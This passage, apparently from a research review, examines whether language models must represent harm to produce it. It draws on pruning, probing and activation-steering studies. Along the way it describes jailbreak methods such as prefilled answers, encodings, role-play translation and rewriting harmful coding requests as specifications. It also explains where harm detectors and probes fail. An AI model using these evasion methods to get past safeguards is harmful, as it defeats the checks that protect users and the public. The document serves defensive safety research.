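The detector might also be responding to the request, which was openly harmful in the prefilled tests and which the markers can attend to. The training conversations are some evidence against this. On Llama-3.1-8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt and separated as the answer grew longer, so the answer must have contributed to the signal.

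A detector can therefore read information about harm deep into a harmful answer, but most easily at a token it inserts. The inserted token, like the instruction that David and Fomin added to prompts, lets the model compute something it might not have computed while writing. The poor results at the latest token may only mean that a single token mid-sentence is a bad place to look, since detectors that combine many tokens have done well on answers.

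### What "requires" can mean

With a prefilled answer, the attacker leaves the request undisguised, so the model represents its harm before the answer begins, and a suitable probe can find that representation. This fits the claim that harmful output requires a representation of harm, if the claim means only that the two always occur together. But the model would have formed the same representation if it had refused. A prompt detector catches this attack because the request is undisguised, not because harmful output requires a representation of harm.

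The argument needs a stronger claim, that the model depends on a representation of harm to write the answer. Kwon's experiments don't support this. Where the harm signal had an effect, it made a harmful answer less likely. Adding it brought refusals back, and under the weaker attack the model tended to refuse the requests with higher harm scores. The harmful answer did depend on the text before it. A model could continue dangerous instructions the way it continues a recipe, because each step fits the one before, whether or not it represents the steps as harmful.

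This doesn't refute the stronger claim. Kwon didn't remove the harmfulness direction to see whether the model could still write the answer, or check whether the base models represent harm as they write. Circuit breakers stop nearly all prefilled answers, but they disrupt the whole activation, not just its harm component.

A model that fails to stop may still use what it represents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a warning about it, and some of Kwon's models called the activity illegal while explaining how to do it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues interpret this as awareness of harm that the drive for fluent text suppresses. If Kwon's base-model result holds up, there may be little to suppress, and the models add a warning when it is a natural thing to write next.

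If the answer doesn't depend on the signal, an attack could weaken the signal without making the answer less harmful. Prefilled words can't weaken it at the prompt stage, but a few words can change the reading at the response stage. Kwon measured activations along the harmfulness direction at the start of the answer. The average was 2.80 without the attack, 0.22 with it, and −0.82 with an unrelated, harmless opening, although the request was equally harmful each time.

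## Pruning experiments: producing harm and recognising it come apart

The experiments in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* left open whether a model can still write a harmful answer without its harm signal. Pruning experiments help to answer this by deleting parts of a model and checking which abilities are left. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used pruning to find a tiny set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that chat models need for writing harmful answers but largely don't need for recognising or explaining harm.

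This result is consistent with the necessity argument, which holds that a model can't write harmful content without representing harm. These models represent harm but can't write harmful content. The same paper also contains experiments in the other direction, but their results are much less clear.

### How the pruning works

To prune a weight is to set it to zero. Orgad and colleagues first disabled refusal in each model and had it answer 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. The loss on an answer, $L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$, is low when the model finds that answer likely. Each weight $W$ then gets a signed importance score, averaged over the answers:

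$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \,\right]$$

The gradient $\partial L / \partial W$ measures how fast the loss changes with the weight, so deleting the weight changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. A negative score therefore means the weight helps the model write harmful answers, and a positive score means it makes harmful answers less likely.

Many weights with negative scores help the model write anything at all. To spare these, the researchers also scored every weight on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign. If $H_q$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that help most with harmful answers, and $B_p$ the fraction $p$ that matter most for harmless ones, they deleted

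$$S(p,q) = H_q \setminus B_p$$

Three made-up weights show how the rule works:

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Vital for harmless answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | No | Deleted |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No | Kept, because it holds harmful answers back |
| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Yes | Kept, because harmless answers need it |

The deleted weights made up about 0.0005–0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Deleting the same number of random weights, matched for location and size, changed almost nothing.

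### What the pruned models could no longer write

The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for responses with more specific, relevant detail. Gaps mark attacks that did not work on the original model.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Optimised string of tokens | 0.281 → 0.002 | | |
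| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of harmful compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning did not lower Llama's score in one case. With 16 examples of harmful compliance in the prompt, the pruned model scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original's 0.218.

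Some of the improvement elsewhere is extra refusal. Pruned models often went back to refusing even after a prefilled opening, and Orgad and colleagues found that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal. Their hardest test therefore both disables refusal and prefills the answer. On AdvBench requests kept out of the pruning data, Llama's score fell from 0.79 to 0.14, and the two Qwen models' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.03 and from 0.66 to 0.06. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions dropped by at most five percentage points. Because these models could no longer refuse, they often repeated themselves or wrote nonsense.

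In the same test on a different collection of harmful requests, more harmful output remained after pruning. The pruned models scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46, compared with 0.67 for Llama before pruning. So roughly half of Llama's harmful output remained on requests unlike those used to choose which weights to prune.

Most of the underlying knowledge survived too. Training the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, and 30 examples could hardly have taught them the subject matter. Some of the new answers, however, had the format of instructions without the substance.

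### Single and double dissociation

Neuroscientists use the same logic when they study patients with brain injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. It suggests that the impaired ability depends on something the other doesn't, but the impaired ability may just be harder, so that any general damage affects it first. A double dissociation adds a second injury with the opposite effect, which rules out difficulty as the explanation for both results, because two abilities can't each be harder than the other.

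Pruning the generation weights produced a single dissociation, impairing the models' ability to write harmful content but largely sparing their ability to recognise it. Llama's score on prefilled answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04, but it still said yes every time it was asked whether a harmful request was harmful. This alone would be weak evidence, because answering yes or no is much easier than writing instructions. But the researchers also asked the models to explain why requests were harmful, which takes several sentences, and a judge model's rating of Llama's explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5.

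Pruning did impair recognition a little. The pruned Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and scores for Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Both models also refused nearly every request for an explanation until the researchers prefilled the first words of the response.

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between generation and refusal. The models still refused after their generation weights were deleted, and still wrote harmful answers after their refusal weights were deleted. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model can represent harm and comply anyway, but refusing a request is different from recognising that it is harmful.

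For the necessity argument, only one of the possible combinations is a counterexample:

| After the damage, the model | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|
| Represents harm and writes harmful answers | Compatible |
| Represents harm but can't write harmful answers | Compatible, and the main pruning result |
| Neither represents harm nor writes harmful answers | Compatible, and expected if writing depends on the representation |
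| Writes harmful answers without representing harm | Refutes it |

A car with fuel and a broken starter won't run, but that doesn't show that it could run without fuel.

### Damaging recognition instead

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights for detecting harm, explaining harm and refusing harmful requests. They tried two sets of refusal weights, one about 2,600 times as large as the other. The results for Qwen2.5-14B come closest to the missing test. The harmful-output scores in the first four rows of the table come from prefilled answers, while the models in the last two rows needed no attack.

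| Weights deleted | Harmful output (0–1) | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Generation | 0.00 | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Explanation | 0.51 | 99% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Refusal, larger set | 0.64 | 18% | 12% | 2.4 |
| Refusal, smaller set | 0.78 | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

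Deleting the detection weights probably didn't remove the model's representation of harm. The pruned model labelled no request harmful, yet it could still explain well why harmful requests were harmful, and it refused 81% of them. The researchers chose which weights to delete using the model's own answers about whether requests were harmful. Those requests came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so nearly all the answers must have been "yes", and the deletion may have removed little more than the tendency to answer "yes".

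Harmful output fell from 0.17 to 0.07, which could mean that generation depends partly on detection. But the original score was already low, and the pruned model's average on language and reasoning tests also fell, from 66% to 51%, so general damage could explain the drop in harmful output. Disabling refusal in the same model would have made the comparison more informative.

Deleting the larger set of refusal weights gives better evidence against the necessity argument. The resulting model could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones (its accuracy averaged 53% over the two groups, against 50% for guessing), yet it wrote harmful answers freely. Its explanations were fluent but wrong. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that the phrase was ambiguous, and to one about building a network of hijacked computers on the grounds that the project would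 be expensive.

If a model's verdict on a request is a good guide to what it represents, this model wrote harmful content without representing the harm. But the verdict is also output, and the deletion may have damaged the model's ability to express a judgement that it still forms internally. An experiment on OLMo-3 provides some evidence for this possibility. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted that model's refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but a linear probe still read moral content with 100% accuracy, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. The moral representations predate safety training, while the refusal direction is mostly a product of it, so removing the refusal direction need not remove the moral representations. Orgad and colleagues measured recognition only by asking the models. Running a harm probe on the pruned Qwen while it writes would directly test whether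 it still represents the harm.

Llama, by contrast, called 99% of harmful requests harmful after the larger deletion of refusal weights, but also 63% of harmless ones. The researchers could not find a set of detection weights to delete selectively, because harm detection, general knowledge and coherent writing all declined together. If detection is that entangled with ordinary language ability, a Llama that can write a coherent harmful answer will also be able to recognise harm, even if neither ability depends on the other. A better method might still separate detection from language ability.

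### Removing the harm signal from the activations

Another way to run the reverse test is to delete a harm direction during generation, without changing the weights. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports doing this in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Deleting the direction at the layer where the harm signal rises most steadily made the models refuse substantially less, while deleting it at an early or late layer changed refusals by only 5 to 8 percentage points. So weakening the harm signal made compliance more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliance needs the signal. But the answers were only 50 tokens long, each deletion removed one direction at one layer, and the experiment measured whether the model complied, not how harmful or useful the answer was.

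Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, deleted far more. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm and removed all 55 directions from five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave unsafe answers to 11 of 100 harmful requests before the removal and to 9 afterwards. Both harmful output and refusal persisted, which suggests that the deletion missed most of what the model uses. In support of this, a new probe trained after removing a single category's direction was still highly accurate. Each original probe had learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten everyday ones, so it may have captured the prompts' topic as much as their harmfulness.

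Results for toxic language fit the necessity argument better. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), changing the toxicity encoded in a model's activations lowered the toxicity of its continuations from 0.163 to 0.050, but made them somewhat less fluent. Compressing and restoring the activations without changing the encoded toxicity lowered the continuations' toxicity only to 0.145. But an insult is harmful because of its wording, so a model preparing to write one has more or less represented the toxicity already. The same need not be true of a model preparing to write instructions for making a poison.

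### A common mechanism that need not represent harm

The pruning results better support premise 3, that different attacks have something internal in common. Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They first removed any request that belonged to both types. Pruning the weights for one type substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other type. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

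This result is stronger than the circuit-breaker results, which may have come from blocking subjects rather than harm. Malware and hate speech share little subject matter, and the pruned models could still discuss the dangers of subjects they no longer gave instructions on. But premise 3 requires a shared representation of content as harmful, and the experiment found shared weights for answering harmful requests. These weights might respond to harm, or they might do something more general, such as continuing an answer on the kinds of subject that safety training taught the model to refuse.

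Pruning also changed how the models responded to harmless questions, which suggests that the deleted weights have a more general role. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice after pruning, up from 2.3%, and the Qwen models began to apologise before answering them. Models learn to refuse some requests for financial advice, so the deleted weights seem to be used both for refused requests and for harmless ones that resemble them. A detector that read the activity of these weights could catch many jailbreaks and still raise false alarms across these harmless requests.

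The separate mechanism also appears mainly in models with safety training. When pruning was allowed to lower general-knowledge scores by at most five points, it reduced prefilled harmful answers by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47.5% in the base version. In OLMo-3, with refusal disabled and a limit of ten points, the reduction was 38.5% after the first round of instruction training and 94.1% after further training to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. This comparison can't separate the effect of the preference training from the effect of more training in general.

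Base models can write harmful answers, and they do so largely with the same weights they use for everything else, so harmful output doesn't require a separate mechanism. A detector might still rely on such a mechanism in a safety-trained model, but an attacker could in principle produce the same text without it.

Not all kinds of harmful output share the same mechanism. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give malicious answers to innocent questions on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the harmful-answer weights before such training, the effect shrank only occasionally. They could reduce it reliably only by deleting a different set of weights.

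### Which parts of the model carry the difference

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), Ganguli and Moraffah use causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They ran six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of prompts such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a cake. They then repeated the harmful run with one component's activations copied from the harmless run. If $P_H$ and $P_N$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P_H^*(M)$ those after replacing component $M$, the indirect effect is

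$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_H - P_N \rVert_1 - \lVert P_H^*(M) - P_N \rVert_1$$

where the distance adds up the differences in probability over all tokens. For example:

| Run | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Distance from the harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Harmful prompt, component replaced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

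The indirect effect in this example is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. In the real models, it was highest in the late layers, mainly in the MLP blocks. It was close to zero in the middle layers and negative in the last layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late layers produce both the harmful content and a signal about it, and that neurons in the last layer act as a gate.

The example shows why that conclusion is too strong. A safety-trained model usually answers a harmful prompt with a refusal, so a component with a large effect may be producing the refusal. The measurement stops at the next token, before the model has written any harmful content. The paired prompts also differ in subject, so the effect includes the difference between bombs and cakes.

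The results for whole layers have a more basic problem. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing every hidden state in a layer. Everything the model computes afterwards depends only on those states, so a full replacement should reproduce the harmless run exactly and give the largest possible effect at every layer. Near-zero or negative effects mean that the replacement was partial or that the prompts didn't line up. In their worked case, the most likely next token after the bomb request was "calor", and replacing a late layer changed it to "shelter", but neither looks like the start of a refusal or of instructions.

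The pruning experiments suggest that harmful generation is spread across many more layers than refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, Orgad and colleagues could reproduce the full effect by pruning only layers 2 to 17 of 32, but no run of eight layers within that range was enough. In the Qwen models, even pruning half the layers wasn't enough. Refusal depended on five to seven consecutive layers in each model.

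### Content without the label

A model's activations can also encode an answer it would refuse to give, even when the prompt is harmless. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used jailbreaks to get three chat models to estimate numbers they normally refuse to estimate, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They then gave the models a neutral sentence that only named the occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations. On Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The probes were trained to predict the model's answers, which may be false.

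Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked on the chat versions too, so safety training had left at least some of this content in place. The probes' predicted values also matched how the chat model ranked occupations in pairwise comparisons, with correlations above 0.7 in the two best cases. This suggests the model uses the content, although Shrivastava and Holtzman didn't change the activations to test this.

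This is an example of the gap between premises 1 and 2. The activations contained the content of a refused answer after a sentence that gave the model no reason to register harm. A harm signal was probably absent, but the study didn't run a harm probe on the neutral sentences to check. The study also tested only numerical answers, and a stored estimate is much simpler than dangerous instructions that the model has to compose step by step.

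Harmful code is a more realistic case. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models 104 harmful programming tasks, written either as plain requests or as ordinary engineering specifications.

| Form of the request | Refusals, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Plain, with words that signal risk | 74–100% |
| Plain, without those words | 38–66% |
| Specification, with those words | 0–9% |
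| Specification, without those words | 0–7% |

The specifications worked even when they kept the alarming words, so hiding the vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. To see what changed inside the models, Chen and colleagues used harmless tasks to find a direction that separates requests for code from requests to explain or review it. In all five models, harmful specifications lay further along this direction than plain requests did. On harmless tasks, asking for code alone had a similar effect, but changing the layout of the request made little difference.

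Removing the alarming words from plain requests moved their activations closer to those of harmless prompts, but rewriting the requests as specifications moved them further away, even from those of harmless specifications. On Qwen3-8B, the distance to harmless plain prompts was 715 for the original requests, 447 without the alarming words and 951 for specifications without them. A detector might therefore be able to pick out the rewritten prompts, though the distance alone doesn't show that it would be detecting harm.

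The researchers then took the average difference in activations between specifications and plain requests, and added it to the activations of requests that the models had refused. Every refusal disappeared. Next they removed the part of this difference that lay along the direction separating harmful from harmless plain requests, a direction that mixes harm with refusal and subject matter. Adding what remained still stopped at least 96% of refusals on three models, but only a third on Llama-3 and none on Llama-2. So some models can start complying without any drop along that direction, while others apparently can't.

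Some refusals were lost because the models' output broke down. A random change of the same size removed 42 of Qwen3's 63 refusals, mostly by making its output degenerate, and half of Mistral's answers to specifications without alarming words were also degenerate. Chen and colleagues say they haven't established that the shift towards code output causes the drop in refusals. They also took their readings before the models began to answer, so they can't tell whether a harm signal appears while a model is writing the code. A weak one did appear during the code attack that Chua and colleagues studied.

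## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject

A security analyst trying to understand a piece of malware and a criminal trying to spread it write about the same subject in much the same words. Premise 2 of the necessity argument holds that the model represents such content as harmful, not only as about malware. Testing this requires keeping the subject fixed and varying only whether the request is harmful, which most of the tests so far did not do.

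### Probes transferred to matched pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used 450 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request is for something that would help to cause harm, and the other is for legitimate work on the same subject, such as analysis, content moderation or authorised defence. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one by hand. The main set has 70 pairs, and three further sets have 43, 120 and 217.

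The probes learned from broad data instead. Schwarz adapted a method that Llorente-Saguer had tested in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). The method takes the highest value of each activation component across the request, then projects the resulting vector onto a difference of means.

The averages came from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 everyday instructions. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the direction and threshold unchanged to new data. The table compares results on the 70 main pairs with results on a broad test set of AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest questions.

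| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | XSTest questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 0% |

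On the other three sets, the probes caught 84–100% of harmful requests and blocked 47–100% of legitimate ones.

The XSTest column helps explain the failure. XSTest questions share alarming words with harmful requests but usually not their subject. These probes let nearly all of them through but blocked most of the legitimate requests that shared a subject with harmful ones, so they seem to have learned to recognise dangerous subjects more than dangerous words.

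The near-perfect scores on broad data mean little. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench requests end in a full stop and everyday instructions mostly don't, so punctuation alone almost separates the two collections. Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz both removed this difference, but two classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same requests, using only words or strings of characters, still reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data.

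On the matched pairs, those text classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing. The activation probes stayed between 0.701 and 0.860; a drop to about 0.5 would have counted against premise 2. So the activations contain information about harm that the probes can still use when the subject no longer separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. The probes probably aren't just detecting that the model is about to refuse, since two of the five models had been altered to stop them refusing. Llorente-Saguer likewise found that such alterations changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in small models.

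How much a probe improves on a text classifier depends on the test. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on a separate dataset.

### Ordering a pair and setting a threshold

In 83–93% of the main pairs, the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one. Ranking requests correctly within pairs is not enough for a working detector, because a filter has to use one threshold for every subject.

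Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for how sensitive the subject is and one for whether the requested action is harmful. Everyday requests average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones average $(3, 1)$. Before rescaling, the direction learned from broad data is $(3, 1)$, so a request at $(x, y)$ scores $3x + y$.

| Subject | Legitimate request | Score | Harmful request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
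| Mildly sensitive | $(2, 0)$ | 6 | $(2, 1)$ | 7 |
| Sensitive | $(3, 0)$ | 9 | $(3, 1)$ | 10 |
| Very sensitive | $(4, 0)$ | 12 | $(4, 1)$ | 13 |

Each harmful request scores higher than the legitimate request on the same subject, but the AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67, because one step in subject changes the score three times as much as the difference between harmful and legitimate does. A threshold of 6.5 catches all three harmful requests and blocks no everyday requests, but it also blocks two of the three legitimate ones.

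Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. When Schwarz chose thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, the error rate averaged over harmful and legitimate requests was still 23–33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data instead missed many harmful requests, catching only 20–67% of them while blocking at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests on one sensitive subject, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 70% of the legitimate ones raises 95 correct alarms and 6,930 false ones, so about one alarm in 74 is correct. A detector that catches 55% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, which is close to the results for logistic regression, raises 55 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and misses 45 harmful requests.

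### Why training on matched pairs recovers the distinction

In the two-number example, a probe trained on the pairs would learn the direction $(0, 1)$ and perfectly separate the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. The activations already contained the second number, but the probe could fit the broad data without relying much on it. When both requests in a pair share a subject, the subject can't predict the label, so the probe has to use other differences between them.

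Schwarz tried this on three of the five models. Classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, with average errors of 4–11%. Applied unchanged to the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, they still reached 0.930 to 0.982. They used a different token and layer from the original probes, which may account for part of the improvement. But the information was clearly present in these models, and the broad probes had mostly failed to detect it.

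It is less certain that this information was about harm. Text classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.954 and 0.955 without access to activations, and in a related check, activation scores added nothing measurable to text-based ones. Language models had drafted both sides of each pair and may have phrased harmful and legitimate requests differently. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels, but in only 72% of its readings did it find that the two requests in a pair had the same form. The high scores therefore show that the label is easy to recover, perhaps from phrasing, but not that the model represents one request as harmful and the other as legitimate.

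Probes that learned the distinction from other text provide better evidence. Schwarz assembled a reference collection of 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used it to fit a whitened difference of means:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Each $\mu$ is the average activation of a class, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary within each class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within a class, as they would with subject. On the 70 pairs, this probe ordered every pair correctly in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. At a threshold set on the reference collection, it caught 94–97% of harmful requests and blocked 16–26% of legitimate ones. On the other sets, it caught 81–91% and blocked 5–14%.

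A detector can therefore learn much of the distinction without training on the pairs used to test it. It is still a poor filter, because catching 95% of harmful requests means blocking 20% of legitimate ones, which would be 1,980 false alarms for the service in the example. It is also unclear what helped, because the training data, the text format and the method of combining tokens all changed along with the formula. Schwarz also chose this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well.

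Wu and Wei took more trouble to remove telltale words. They paired each harmful request with a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible, for example by replacing banknotes with stage money. Whenever a word kept turning up on one side, they had later pairs use it on the other. As in their tests with disguised requests, the error (1 − AUROC) fell as models grew. For a model with $N$ parameters and enough labelled examples, it was roughly

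$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Some twins change the subject as well as the harm, though, since stage money is a different subject from counterfeiting.

### What the main experiment leaves open

All the probes in Schwarz's main experiment read the request, so the experiment doesn't test whether harm can be detected in the response. Two requests about the same malware may look alike but get quite different answers, one explaining what the program does and the other giving steps for deploying it.

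In a supplementary test, Schwarz compared activations over at most the first 20 tokens of each answer, which rarely extend past the introduction, with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. This answer detector had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 on the 70 pairs, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the original prompt probes on the same three models. The two methods used different reference data, so the gain may not come from reading the answer instead of the prompt. At its fixed threshold, the answer detector caught 90–99% of harmful requests, but it also blocked 46–74% of legitimate ones and 63–70% of the harmless XSTest questions.

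### Probes that react to keywords

Detectors that read whole exchanges can make the same mistake. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that score an exchange token by token for signs of biological or chemical weapons. Training usually gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few technical terms can decide the result. One probe wrongly flagged a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and had suggested some that resembled real ones.

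He and colleagues designed a probe to rely less on single words. It averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, $\bar z_t$, and then averages the $K = 8$ highest windows:

$$z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

Another term in the loss penalises uneven scores on harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes.

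The subject still made a large difference. The table shows how well the new probe distinguished one set of harmful chemistry examples from different sets of harmless ones. Scores are the area under the detection curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, where 100% is perfect.

| Harmless examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages on other subjects | 87.6% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
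| Users' chemistry questions | 68.0% | 69.9% | 76.8% |
| Science exam questions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

The probe was much worse at separating ordinary chemistry questions from harmful ones than at separating messages on other subjects. But it separated exam questions best of all, even though many were about chemistry, so it wasn't detecting chemistry alone. Harmful requests rarely take the form of exam questions, whereas a real user's chemistry question can resemble a harmful request in both subject and form.

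He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts that use dangerous biological terms in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on them, as did a language model trained to classify the text directly. Evidently, detectors that read activations are not the only ones that rely on keywords. Even the new probe had trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms, and most probes flagged a request for tips on a game about spreading a disease.

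A test with encoded text shows that these probes depend on what the model understands, not only on spelling. When the underlying Llama model couldn't read an encoding, AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. After researchers taught the model the encoding, the same probes reached 0.96 to 0.99. However, a probe for subject matter would have improved in the same way.

### When harm depends on a rule

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that receive a rule and a case and judge whether the case breaks the rule. Their own difference-of-means probe had learned which cases sound like violations, and it performed about equally well whether or not it received the correct rule. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from an unrelated field.

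For a stricter test they crossed two rules with two cases, 200 times over. A simplified version might look like this:

| Rule | Data kept for 60 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violation | Allowed |

Neither the rule nor the case predicts the label by itself, and a classifier based on words scores exactly 0.5. This makes the design cleaner than Schwarz's pairs, where the wording revealed much about the label. The existing probes scored 0.50 to 0.54, and the best probe trained on this data reached 0.67. A guard model built to read custom rules scored 0.535. In a related test, it correctly located the relevant clause in 91–95% of cases, yet changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct.

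An ordinary language model acting as judge can do this task when it reasons step by step. It scored 0.849 that way and 0.507 when it had to answer in one token, although Sadhu and colleagues ran the step-by-step test on only 40 of the 200 sets. The activations contain the rule and the case, but the model may not work out how they combine until it reasons about them. If harm depends on such a combination, a model could write the whole answer without working out that it is harmful.

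Wu and Wei had more success with pairs that show the same content once with a policy clause it breaks and once with one it doesn't. Error again fell as models grew. But their clauses come from lists of harm categories, so a probe may do well by checking whether the content and the clause are about the same subject, which doesn't work when both clauses are about how long to keep data.

### Harm that the text does not contain

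Schwarz writes the label that a detector should predict as

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

where $T$ is the text of the request, $I$ is what the person intends, and $C$ is the context, including the person's role and whether they have permission. A model's activations depend only on the text it receives. If two people send the same text and only one has permission to test the system they ask about, the activations are identical, and every detector gives both the same score.

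Suppose 100 people send that text and 10 of them mean harm. A detector can either block all 100, including the 90 with a legitimate purpose, or let the 10 through with the rest. A larger model or a better probe makes no difference. Activations contain as much information about harm as the text does, which made premise 1 nearly trivial, but they can't contain more. Schwarz instead suggests using verified evidence of identity and authorisation, which has to come from outside the probe.

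Many ordinary requests come close to this situation. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that JailbreakBench pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, and that the harmless request is often dual-use and differs from its partner only in intent. For example, one harmless request asks for a program that encrypts a user's files, and its harmful partner asks for ransomware. Someone who intends to extort money can send the harmless request and use the resulting program. Neither the request nor the program would reveal that intent, because both would be the same whoever had asked.

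For harm of this kind, premise 2 is false. A model can write a program that someone uses for extortion without representing it as harmful, since nothing in the conversation makes it harmful. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their argument to content a model should never produce, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. The argument needs this restriction, which excludes much of what security researchers, chemists and people posing as them ask for.

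Harm can also come from combining pieces that are harmless separately. He et al. mention systems that draw on several documents or tools, where a harmful instruction may become visible only when the sources are combined. If all the pieces reach the model in one conversation, its activations could in principle reflect the combination, though the experiments with rules suggest that they won't always do so. If a person collects the pieces in separate conversations, the activations in each one depend only on that conversation's text, so a detector that reads them one at a time can't detect the combined harm.

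## Deployed classifiers: from reading prompts to reading whole exchanges

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on fixed sets of requests to small open models. Anthropic's classifiers have faced more realistic attackers, because they guard models that the public uses and the company pays people to try to get past the classifiers. They mainly target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is the kind of content Zou and colleagues limited their argument to.

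### Probes that read only the prompt

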